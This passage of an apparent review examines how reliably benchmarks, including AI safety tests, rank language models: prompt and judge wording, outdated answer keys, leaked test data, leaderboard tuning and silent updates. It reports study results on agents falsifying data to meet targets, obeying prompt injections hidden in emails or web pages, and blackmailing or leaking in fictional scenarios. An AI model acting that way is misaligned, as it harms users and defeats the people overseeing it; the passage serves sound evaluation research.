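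A flip rate above zero means that the measured order changes somewhere on the list, but it doesn't measure the size of the change, since a lead of one question counts the same as a lead of 50. Two equally good models would have a flip rate near 0.5, so a high rate can indicate a tie, and even a rate of zero doesn't rule one out. Each test had only about 295 questions, and the standard error of a gap on XSTest is roughly 2.6 points if the correlation between the models' results is again 0.3. The rate also depends on which settings the researchers included, so it doesn't estimate how often evaluators would disagree in practice.

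The XSTest result may not extend to larger models. Under four basic settings, the range of Qwen's XSTest scores shrank from 34.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter version to 6.8 for the 32-billion one. Yi's range also shrank with size, from 13.9 points to 2.0. But on TruthfulQA the larger versions had wider ranges than the smaller ones, up to 63 points for Qwen.

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen-2.5-7B through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% with lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% with HELM and 67.7% with Inspect AI, a range of 21.7 points. On BBQ, it scored 91.0% with HELM and 68.3% with Inspect AI. The packages score different things under the same test name. For TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of whole answers, while Inspect AI compares those of the letters A to D. The packages may also have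 drawn different questions. Testing one model can't show whether the packages would rank models differently, but the gaps do show that it is risky to compare developers' published scores when they used different packages.

### Prompts chosen for their scores

When developers can choose the prompt, a model may rank higher because its developers did a better job of searching for prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare the texts. With help from language models, they wrote roughly 40 suitable instructions for each of 11 datasets. When bge-large used its best instructions and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third.

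Any of the six models could rank first if it had its best instructions and all the others had their worst. No public leaderboard works that way, because each developer controls only its own prompts. The result is an upper limit on how much someone who runs the whole comparison could change the ranking by choosing the instructions. All six are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters.

The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the ranking. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a judge score four models' answers using five versions of the same instructions, which human reviewers had checked for equivalent meaning. On one dialogue task, all five versions gave the same ranking. On a test of factual answers, the average tau between rankings was only 0.18, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. Each comparison used 100 answers per task,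 averaged over three samples. Four models make only six pairs, so small changes in the judge's scores could produce a tau this low if the models were nearly tied.

This qualifies the remedy that Hua and colleagues recommend. They varied the prompts given to the tested models but kept the judge's instructions for each test fixed, so their results do not show whether rankings survive when those instructions are reworded. Averaging many judgments seems to help. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared three judge prompts for grading solutions to research-level mathematics, with 64 judgments per solution. The prompts changed the scale of the scores, but the rankings of the solutions correlated above 0.9. Harm benchmarks also use judges, often without a correct answer to compare against.

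### Three remedies

One remedy is a fixed public standard. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) specifies the prompt format, the solved examples, the correction for option length and the scoring method, so that laboratories can reproduce each other's results. A standard also stops developers from picking a prompt for its score. Laboratories using the same standard would agree on an order, but that order might not hold in other formats. In Parupudi's grid, a standard with plain letters would always put Gemma 4 31B first, while one with digits would always put Qwen3 14B first.

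A single format can also be unfair to some models. Small models without instruction tuning do badly with lettered options, so OLMES allows cloze scoring for them and lettered options for larger models. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two formats across 22 models and proposes choosing the format to suit the model.

A second remedy is to average over many prompts, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend. This reduces the influence of any one format, which adding more questions cannot do. On XSTest, where all six possible orders of the three models occurred, the averages over the 48 settings were 85% for Mistral, 80% for Qwen and 76% for Yi. These averages give a clear order, but that order depends on how many settings of each kind are included, just as an overall safety score depends on the mix of requests. An average over formats with letters is also of little use to a company that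 always uses digits.

Averaging over judge prompts brings similar benefits and takes similar extra computation. Subasic and colleagues found that averaging the scores from five versions of a prompt raised the correlation with human scores from between 0.42 and 0.49 to about 0.55 on three datasets. This takes five judgments per answer instead of one, but a small classifier that predicted when more were needed reduced the number to about two. They did not compare this with using the same prompt five times, so some of the gain may come from repetition.

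For someone choosing a model, the best remedy is to test the candidates in the format in which they will be used. If software will insert each request into a fixed template and read a label from the reply, the test should use that template and count unreadable replies as failures. If people will type freely and read the replies themselves, the test should include their typos and use a judge that accepts any correct wording. For safety, whether the test uses multiple-choice questions or open requests can matter more than any of these details.

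If the company can adapt the prompt to each model, it should put equal effort into each candidate, then compare them on requests that weren't used to adapt the prompts, to avoid the winner's curse. If the product will use several formats, the company should compare the models in each one. As with types of request, a model that leads in every format also leads on any mixture of them.

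## How rankings age

A company can test its candidates on the right requests, in the format its product uses, and still choose from an outdated ranking. Premise 4 is that the order still holds at the time of use, and it can fail in four ways. The world changes, so people ask for different things and some correct answers become wrong. Test questions get into training data. Developers tune their models to a particular test. A provider can also change the model behind a product name.

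### Old scores as forecasts

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) treat a test score as a forecast of how well a model will do later. They tested 19 open models on 12 datasets with items dated from 1999 to 2025, including news questions, patents, legal citations and software vulnerabilities. The 19 include six Qwen3 models counted twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The models stayed fixed, so any trend in their scores came from the items.

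The researchers then used each model's scores on earlier items to predict its score on items from a given year or month. Older scores produced larger errors. The table compares four forecasts by their average error, in points out of 100.

| Forecast | Error, yearly data | Error, monthly data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Most recent score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Average that gives recent scores more weight | 2.09 | 1.37 |
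| Chronos-2, a neural network for forecasting | 1.94 | 1.34 |

The most recent score was about a third more accurate than the pooled average on yearly data and a fifth more accurate on monthly data. Scores lost accuracy faster with age on LiveCodeBench, a programming test with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. When related versions of a model were grouped together, the error rose from 0.082 for one-month-old scores to 0.187 for twelve-month-old scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

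A large prediction error does not imply a reversal, because part of the error can be the same for every model. Thomas and colleagues therefore split the error e for model m into two parts:

e(m) = average error across all models + remainder(m).

Error shared by all the models does not change their order, so only the remaining error can make a ranking wrong. When the researchers removed the shared error, the most recent score's advantage over the pooled average fell from 35.1% to 25.5% on yearly data and from 19.8% to 3.3% on monthly data. Most of its advantage on monthly data therefore did not help rank the models.

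They also picked the model with the best forecast from every possible shortlist of the 19 models and checked whether it did best in the next period. On yearly data, choosing by the most recent score or by Chronos-2's forecast found the best model more often than choosing by the pooled average. Forecasts that took time into account roughly halved the share of choices that fell more than two accuracy points below the best model. On monthly data, Chronos-2 still did better than the pooled average, but the most recent score did worse. A single month has fewer items, so noise probably put the wrong model first more often. A buyer should give recent results more weight without relying on the latest month alone.

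The pooled average failed worst on a dataset of scientific papers that models had to sort into 172 subjects by title. Llama-3.1-70B ranked first on the pooled average in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Llama had led on the older papers, which continued to dominate the average.

These tests measure ability, and most of the questions are older than the models. The results show how a question's date affects a ranking, but they don't cover what happens after release, when attackers can study a model and look for new jailbreaks.

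### Answer keys that have expired

The answer key for SelfAware, a test from 2023, lists China as the country with the most people, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in five tests of factual knowledge. They selected the questions whose answers change over time, searched the web for the current answers, and compared these with the answer keys and with the replies of eight models.

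In July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answer keys, depending on the test. The true shares may be somewhat lower, because human reviewers judged only about 90% of the retrieved answers accurate.

The penalty for giving current answers differed between models. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, compared with 9.5% for Llama-3.2-3B. If a tenth of a test's questions are time-sensitive, this difference lowers GPT-4o-mini's score by about 1.5 points relative to Llama's, which is enough to reverse a narrow lead.

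An outdated answer key can mark correct answers wrong and outdated answers right. Jiang and colleagues measured the net effect as accuracy by current facts minus accuracy by the answer key. This difference was positive in 70% of their comparisons, so the models usually lost more marks than they gained. A safety test can have the same fault if it grades medical or legal advice by rules that have since changed.

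### Test questions in the training data

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the data that developers collect from the web. This favors models trained after the test appeared. For example, suppose model A has seen none of the questions and answers 70% of them correctly. Model B would answer 65% of new questions correctly, but 30% of the test was in its training data, and it gets 95% of that part right. B scores 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 65 = 74% and ranks above A, although A would do better on new questions.

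LiveCodeBench dates its problems so that evaluators can exclude those published before a model's training data ends. Thomas and colleagues used these dates to check whether leaked problems explained the advantage of recent scores. The most recent score had a 45.1% smaller error than the pooled average on the full data, and a 39.0% smaller error when they kept only months after each model's training cutoff. Leaked problems therefore can't account for most of the advantage.

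Keeping test questions secret doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who has never seen the questions can still train on the same kind of task and neglect other kinds. A model tuned to refuse short English requests for weapons advice could improve on a secret test of such requests and remain unsafe in longer conversations.

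### Tuning to Chatbot Arena

Researchers have publicly disputed the rankings on Chatbot Arena, which are based on users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million of its head-to-head comparisons and 243 models. It found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

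When a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, the winner's curse inflates that score. If the versions are equally good, the highest of ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, and the highest of 50 about 2.2. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. The leaderboard's operators, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals around these scores overlap. The overlap is consistent with both sides' positions, because the difference was noise and a company that is allowed to hide the lower score benefits from that noise.

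The versions may also really differ, in which case testing finds the one Arena's voters like best. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, although their intervals overlapped too.

The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between versions, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such scores, a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of comparisons, and one with a 50-point lead wins 57%. LMArena's figure appears to cover only the gain from luck, which fresh votes remove. LMArena treats any remaining gain as a real improvement, which it is for Arena's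 voters, but a buyer with other needs may not benefit from it.

Companies also received very unequal amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. LMArena disputed a figure of about 9% for open models and gave 40.9%. Most of that disagreement is about definitions, because the 9% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%.

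Access to this data can raise scores on similar tests. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't measure gains on Chatbot Arena itself. The result still shows that a model can overtake a rival on one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

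Meta's Llama 4 shows how such tuning can mislead a buyer. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Arena called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released for public download to the leaderboard.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of models that were tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also provides a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena had stopped showing 205 models to voters but had officially listed only 47 of them. Arena still lets companies test several versions privately and withdraw them, and it did not adopt the proposal to publish every private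 score. The new rules therefore reduce the effect of luck more than the effect of tuning.

### When the model changes

The model itself can also change while its name stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note that DeepSeek has used the name deepseek-chat for several versions of its model since May 2024. All nine providers they examined offer version-specific names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one described in its safety report. A buyer should therefore ask for a specific version by name, though the provider can still change the filters or hidden instructions around it.

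Changes between versions can be large enough to affect safety comparisons. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) pressures agents to meet a performance target that they can reach by breaking a rule, such as by falsifying data. The researchers tested old and new versions from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios, each worded two ways. The table gives the share of runs with a serious violation.

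| Product line | Versions | Old rate | New rate | Old place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | 2 | 2 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | 6 | 7 (tie) |
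| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | 7 | 9 |
| MiniMax | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | 9 | 7 (tie) |

The rate fell in five lines and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT were larger than noise could explain. The order of the lines changed less than these increases might suggest. The first three kept their places, and Kendall's tau between the two orders is 0.75. GPT stayed second even though its rate more than tripled and its lead over GLM shrank from 24 points to 4.

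Grok and Gemini Pro are the clearest candidate for a reversal. The old Grok's rate was 15.6 points lower than the old Gemini's, and the new Grok's is 19 points higher than the new Gemini's. The researchers confirmed the new gap in their analysis. With only 40 scenarios, the old gap could be noise, so the old models may have been tied, with a clear gap appearing only between the new ones.

Other studies find that rates change more than rankings. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, a 2026 study, tested eight model releases with harmful requests in text and images. Attacks succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. But Claude was the safest family in both rounds, and Pixtral was the riskiest.

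Updates can also make models much safer. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, Qwen3.8-27B withstood attacks in 310 of 812 setups in which its predecessor had failed at least once, and the reverse was true in only five. But comparing only the first and latest versions can hide a setback in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared how often models write code that works with how often they write code that is also secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was smaller in the newest version than in the first, but in one analysis it had widened in the middle version. A company still using the middle version would learn little about that version's security from the results for the other two.

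### A safety test with new prompts

Publishers can respond to this by renewing the test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates a 2024 test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Its software searches for new laws and policies, adds the risks they name, and uses language models to write more natural prompts. The researchers ran 14 models on the English prompts of both versions, with the same judge. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the model refused every prompt.

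The new prompts lowered the average score by 0.06, but the effect ranged from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.20. The top three models and the last one kept their places, but the middle of the ranking changed considerably.

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Old place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 4 | 9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 6 | 5 |
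| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 11 | 7 |

Of the 91 pairs of models, 15 changed order and one was tied both times, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.66. Many of the reversed pairs had close scores, but some changes are too large to be noise. Kimi K2 led Grok 4.3 by 7 points on the old prompts and trailed it by 10 on the new ones. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 8 points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B to 15 points behind. With 670 prompts, the standard error of such a gap is about 2 points, if the old set was at least as large.

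How much this matters to a buyer depends on which models they are considering. A buyer who could choose any model would have picked GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 on both the old and new prompts, although both models' perfect scores came entirely from filters that blocked the prompts before they reached the model. A buyer who needed an open-weight model would have picked Kimi K2 based on the old prompts and Qwen3-235B based on the new ones.

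Age may not be the only cause, because the new prompts also differ in style. They are more natural, and half of them open with an appeal to authority. A model could rank lower on them because developers had trained it against the 2024 prompts or because it handles this style badly, and the scores alone don't show which.

### Comparing scores from different dates

A refreshed test is more relevant, but its scores can't be compared with older ones. On the new prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored only 0.49. Comparing Gemini's new score with DeepSeek's 0.69 on the 2024 prompts would make DeepSeek look better.

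One solution is to run some older models on every new version of a benchmark and report other models' scores relative to theirs. Arena began anchoring its agent scores to a set of established models in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*. The adjustment depends on which models serve as anchors. The new AIR-BENCH prompts are 2 points harder than the old ones with GPT-4o as the anchor, but 20 points harder with DeepSeek V3.2. A broad set of anchors reduces this problem, as long as providers keep the old models available.

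Changing the scoring rules can alter a ranking, just as new prompts can. In October 2026, Arena stopped measuring how quickly agents recovered from failed commands and began counting how often their commands failed. It reported that many models had moved in the ranking. A month later, it introduced stricter rules for its index of unauthorized and deceptive actions by agents. Most models' failure rates rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same.

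Keeping the questions secret slows both leaks and tuning, but every published result gives something away. Truong and colleagues describe this trade-off mathematically for a test that draws k tasks in each round:

- The variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks, so more tasks make the score less noisy.
- After t rounds, the developer has seen kt tasks. The upper limit on the harm from specializing is proportional to kt/(kt + F), where F is the number of tasks that matter.

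If F is 1,000 and the test runs monthly for a year, drawing 5 tasks at a time gives a ratio of 0.06, and drawing 20 gives 0.19. Using four times as many tasks halves the noise but roughly triples the limit on the harm. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to keep adding new kinds of task, because developers can still learn what to specialize in from fresh examples of the old kinds. But new kinds of task make scores from different dates harder to compare.

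A buyer can avoid most of these difficulties by running the candidates on the same day and on the same items, some old and some new. If the buyer repeats the old items at intervals and a model's score on them moves by more than noise, the provider has probably changed the model or the software around it. If a model does much better on old public items than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, and its rivals don't, leaked questions or tuning probably helped its rank on the public test.

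## Whether safety tests agree on which model is safer

Premise 5 is that the score measures the kind of safety that matters for the product. A ranking can fail this premise even if it is precise, current and matched to the product's format. Nobody can observe a model's safety directly, so researchers check the premise by ranking the same models with several safety tests and comparing the rankings.

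Safety tests may disagree about which model is safer because safety is several properties, such as refusing harmful requests, ignoring instructions hidden in a document and protecting personal data. A model can do better than its rivals on one and worse on another, so a buyer can learn something about the models from the disagreement. Safety could also be a single property that some tests measure badly, in which case the disagreement only shows that those tests are faulty.

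Safety tests may disagree about which model is safer because safety is several properties or because the tests are poor measures. If safety is several properties, only tests of different behaviors should disagree. If the tests are poor measures, tests of the same behavior will disagree too.

### Five tests built on the same policies

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five tests that all take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each test has a set of requests and a scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. The researchers ran 13 open models on all five sets of requests and scored every reply with all five scorers, which gave 25 pairings of request set and scorer. Because every scorer read the same replies, differences between scorers can't come from chance variation in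 what the models wrote.

The scorers have very different thresholds. HarmEval's scorer counts any reply that raises an ethical concern as unsafe, JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details, and ForbiddenQuestions' counts almost any answer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer rated 97% of replies to the ForbiddenQuestions requests unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer rated about 45% of the same replies unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%.

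Changing the scorer moved the models' unsafe rates more than changing the requests did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across sets of requests. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive (p = 0.05). The scorers disagreed most about replies to HarmEval's requests, which its designers had filtered for toxic wording, and least about replies to StrongREJECT's, which have specific, checkable answers.

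The researchers also compared the models' ranks, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it rated nearly everything unsafe and so barely separated the models. Across the other combinations, Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose makers had removed their refusals were always among the four least safe.

The middle of the ranking was less stable. The three models that moved most were all fine-tuned for a particular field. WiroAI-Finance ranged over nine places, and Meditron3 and Llama-Finance-8B each ranged over six. The study did not test individual pairs, so some of this movement may be swaps between models with nearly equal rates. Still, the scorer will probably matter more when a company is choosing between specialized models than when it is choosing between a very cautious model and a model without safeguards.

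### Concrete harms and contested ones

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared the rankings separately for ten types of harm, using a method from psychological testing. For each type, they calculated two average Spearman correlations:

- Between tests: how well different tests agree on the order of models for this type of harm.
- Within a test: how well a test's order for this type matches its own order for other types.

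If the tests measure a distinct property such as "safety about fraud", the correlation between tests should be the higher of the two.

| Type of harm | Between tests | Within a test |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
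| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only four of the ten types of harm met this criterion, all by small margins, the widest being 0.03 for fraud. A narrow margin can mean that the tests work well but the types of harm aren't separate properties. For fraud, both correlations are above 0.8, so a model that is safer than its rivals on fraud in one test is usually safer on fraud in another and on other harms too. A general tendency to refuse would produce this pattern. The mix of models would too, because the models without refusals rank near the bottom on almost everything, which raises every correlation.

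Privacy is different. Within a test, models rank in a similar order on privacy and on other harms, but two tests of privacy hardly agree on the order. Noise from having few requests can't easily explain this, because it would also lower the correlation within a test. The tests probably use "privacy" to mean different things. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the requests on which scorers disagreed most, they found questions such as how someone could use data breaches to obtain private information. Some scorers counted any substantive explanation as harmful, while others counted only usable instructions.

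### Twelve wordings of one set of instructions

The scorers in that study differed in what they counted as harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the definition fixed and varied only the wording of the judge's instructions. All 12 versions defined harm as specific information that someone could act on. Some called for a separate assessment of each claim, and others for one overall verdict. Half described the judge as a safety expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge how six models, including itself, replied to 400 HarmBench requests.

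DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 versions, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. Rewording alone, with the same structure and the same description of the judge, changed one model's rate by 20.1 points. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the total. Their average harm rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other type of request.

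The ranking changed much less. The average Kendall's tau between two versions was 0.89, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.96. On average, fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harm rate under every version. MiniMax M2 had the lowest under 11 versions and tied with GPT-4.1 for the lowest under the other. Only models that were close together changed order.

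GLM-5 was less safe than Claude Sonnet under some versions and roughly level with it under others. Its harm rate was as much as 7.2 points higher than Claude's and never more than 1.8 points lower. That 1.8-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.2 points if the correlation between the two models' failures is 0.3. Zhang describes the order of the two models as "not robust" because it flipped between versions in 84% of simulated resamples of the requests, but the measured rates suggest a weaker conclusion. No pair of models in the study met the earlier test for a reversal, which requires a clear lead in each direction.

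The order was less stable with several judge models. In a second analysis, Zhang divided the 12 versions among three judges, and the average tau fell to 0.74, which means about two of the 15 pairs changed order. Each judge had different versions, so the analysis can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording. The rankings were still much steadier than those in *SafetyRepro*, where the changes of setting affected the models' replies as well as the scoring.

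### Tests of different behavior in agents

Tests of different behaviors disagree much more about which model is safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models on four tests. In AgentHarm, the user asks the agent to carry out a harmful task. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other data that the agent reads. ODCV-Bench, which the previous section used to compare old and new model versions, tests whether agents will break a rule to meet a performance target. The table shows results for six of the models, and higher figures mean less safe behavior.

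| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

To measure agreement among all four rankings at once, Li and colleagues used Kendall's W, which is 1 when every ranking is identical. It was 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results (p = 0.94). With m rankings and no ties, W is related to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings by

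average correlation = (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

Four unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.25. The observed W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.2, so the tests agreed slightly less than expected by chance. None of the six pairs of tests had a significant correlation after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest correlation, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, was negative (tau = −0.53).

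Despite these figures, the tests may still partly agree on which models are safer. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.83, so the study could easily miss moderate agreement. The tests also separated some models poorly. Ten of the 12 tied at zero on InjecAgent. On AgentHarm, which had 50 tasks, five models scored between 4% and 6%.

Some reversals are far too large to be noise. Claude Opus 4.6 was 68 points safer than Grok 4.20 on AgentHarm and 55 points safer on ODCV-Bench, but 60 points less safe on AgentDojo. Llama 4 Maverick was safer than Grok 4.20 on ODCV-Bench but less safe on both injection tests. In each of these comparisons, the two models' intervals are far apart.

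The disagreement between the two injection tests is harder to explain. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the hidden instructions every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, although both tests are meant to measure the same behavior. Li and colleagues attribute the AgentDojo result to capable agents following every instruction they read, but such agents should also have failed InjecAgent. Newer models may have learned to recognize InjecAgent's attacks, or one of the tests may have been run or scored incorrectly. Li and colleagues point out that the models ranked in similar orders in four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces (tau of 0.76 to 0.92). That rules out one unusual workplace as the cause, but a fault common to all of them would give equally consistent results.

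### Safety scores and general ability

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, repeated part of this comparison with a larger set of older models. They ran 18 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score on AgentHarm but correctly recognized only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge, the worst result of any model. GPT-4.1-nano was the best model on InjecAgent and 13th on AgentHarm. In the published scores, AgentHarm and InjecAgent rank 90 of 148 untied pairs of models (61%) in opposite orders, but 18 models are too few to distinguish this from no relation between the two tests.

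Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between performance on AgentHarm and the number of harmless records a model recognized in R-Judge (Spearman +0.02). They had first found an apparent trade-off among seven of these models, with a correlation of −0.64. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Showing that two kinds of safety conflict, or that they go together, therefore takes more than a handful of models.

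R-Judge also shows how a scoring formula can produce a misleading order. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time has an F1 of

2π/(1 + π).

When 52.7% of records are unsafe, a program that flags every record as unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. A buyer who ranked by F1 would have placed this program above five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

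Safety scores may also mostly measure general ability. Wang and colleagues compared them with scores on MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge, and found that the strength of the correlation depended on the safety measure. On R-Judge, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records recognized as safe.

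The relation between general ability and safety also depended on the kind of safety measured. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more ordinary customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behavior). In a larger group of 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16. These results don't support using general ability as a substitute for a safety test.

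Ability can affect AgentHarm scores in another way, because the test counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. This may help weak models, but it can't fully explain why Llama-3.1-8B ranked first, since Mistral-Nemo had a slightly lower GPQA score and was among the four worst models on AgentHarm.

### A ranking that disappeared on new prompts

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared two safety rankings of the same 24 models and found almost no relation between them (tau = −0.016, with an interval from −0.39 to 0.36). One ranking came from aiXamine, the same team's earlier leaderboard. The other came from new harmful requests, which language models wrote from a database of real AI incidents. Three separate runs of this process ranked the models in nearly the same order (average tau = 0.93), so the new ranking is not just noise.

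The disagreement came mainly from two of the tests in aiXamine's safety score, not from the age of the old prompts. The score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two use content-moderation software to check replies for harmful language. With only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670 (interval 0.48 to 0.84), close to the 0.66 between the 2024 and new prompts of AIR-BENCH Live. The two moderation tests had a tau of −0.121 with the new ranking.

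Deniz and colleagues conclude that averaging tests of different properties eliminated the agreement. Much of the effect comes from the five Qwen 3.5 models, which took the last five places on the old ranking but ranked third to sixth on the new requests. For the other 19 models, the published scores give a tau of about 0.26. On ten models that HELM Safety also covers, none of them from Qwen, aiXamine's full average had a tau of 0.47 with the new ranking.

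Deniz and colleagues' explanation for the moderation tests is also incomplete. They say that models that refuse most harmful requests get low moderation scores because their replies contain little for the software to flag, but a refusal contains no harmful language and should pass. The Qwen models' score of about 42% on one of these tests could therefore reflect a fault in the test rather than another kind of safety. The new scores may also be unreliable, because the paper gives Gemma-3-27B a safe rate of 85.5% in one place and 13.5% in another.

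HELM Safety partly tests the claim about mixing. Its average includes XSTest, which penalizes models for refusing harmless requests, and a test of bias. XSTest's ranking was negatively correlated with the new one (tau of −0.51), and the bias test's ranking was almost unrelated to it (0.07). The ranking by HELM's overall mean still had a tau of 0.60 with the new one. An average over different properties can therefore still rank models usefully if enough of its tests measure the behavior the buyer cares about.

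### The same requests in other languages

Two tests can also differ only in language. A model's safeguards often work less well outside English, but the order of models changes only if some lose more than others. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these effects using 1.9 million replies to 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They tested 16 models, most of them at several sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. In simplified notation, their model of a safe reply is

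P(safe) = σ(αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − hᵢL]).

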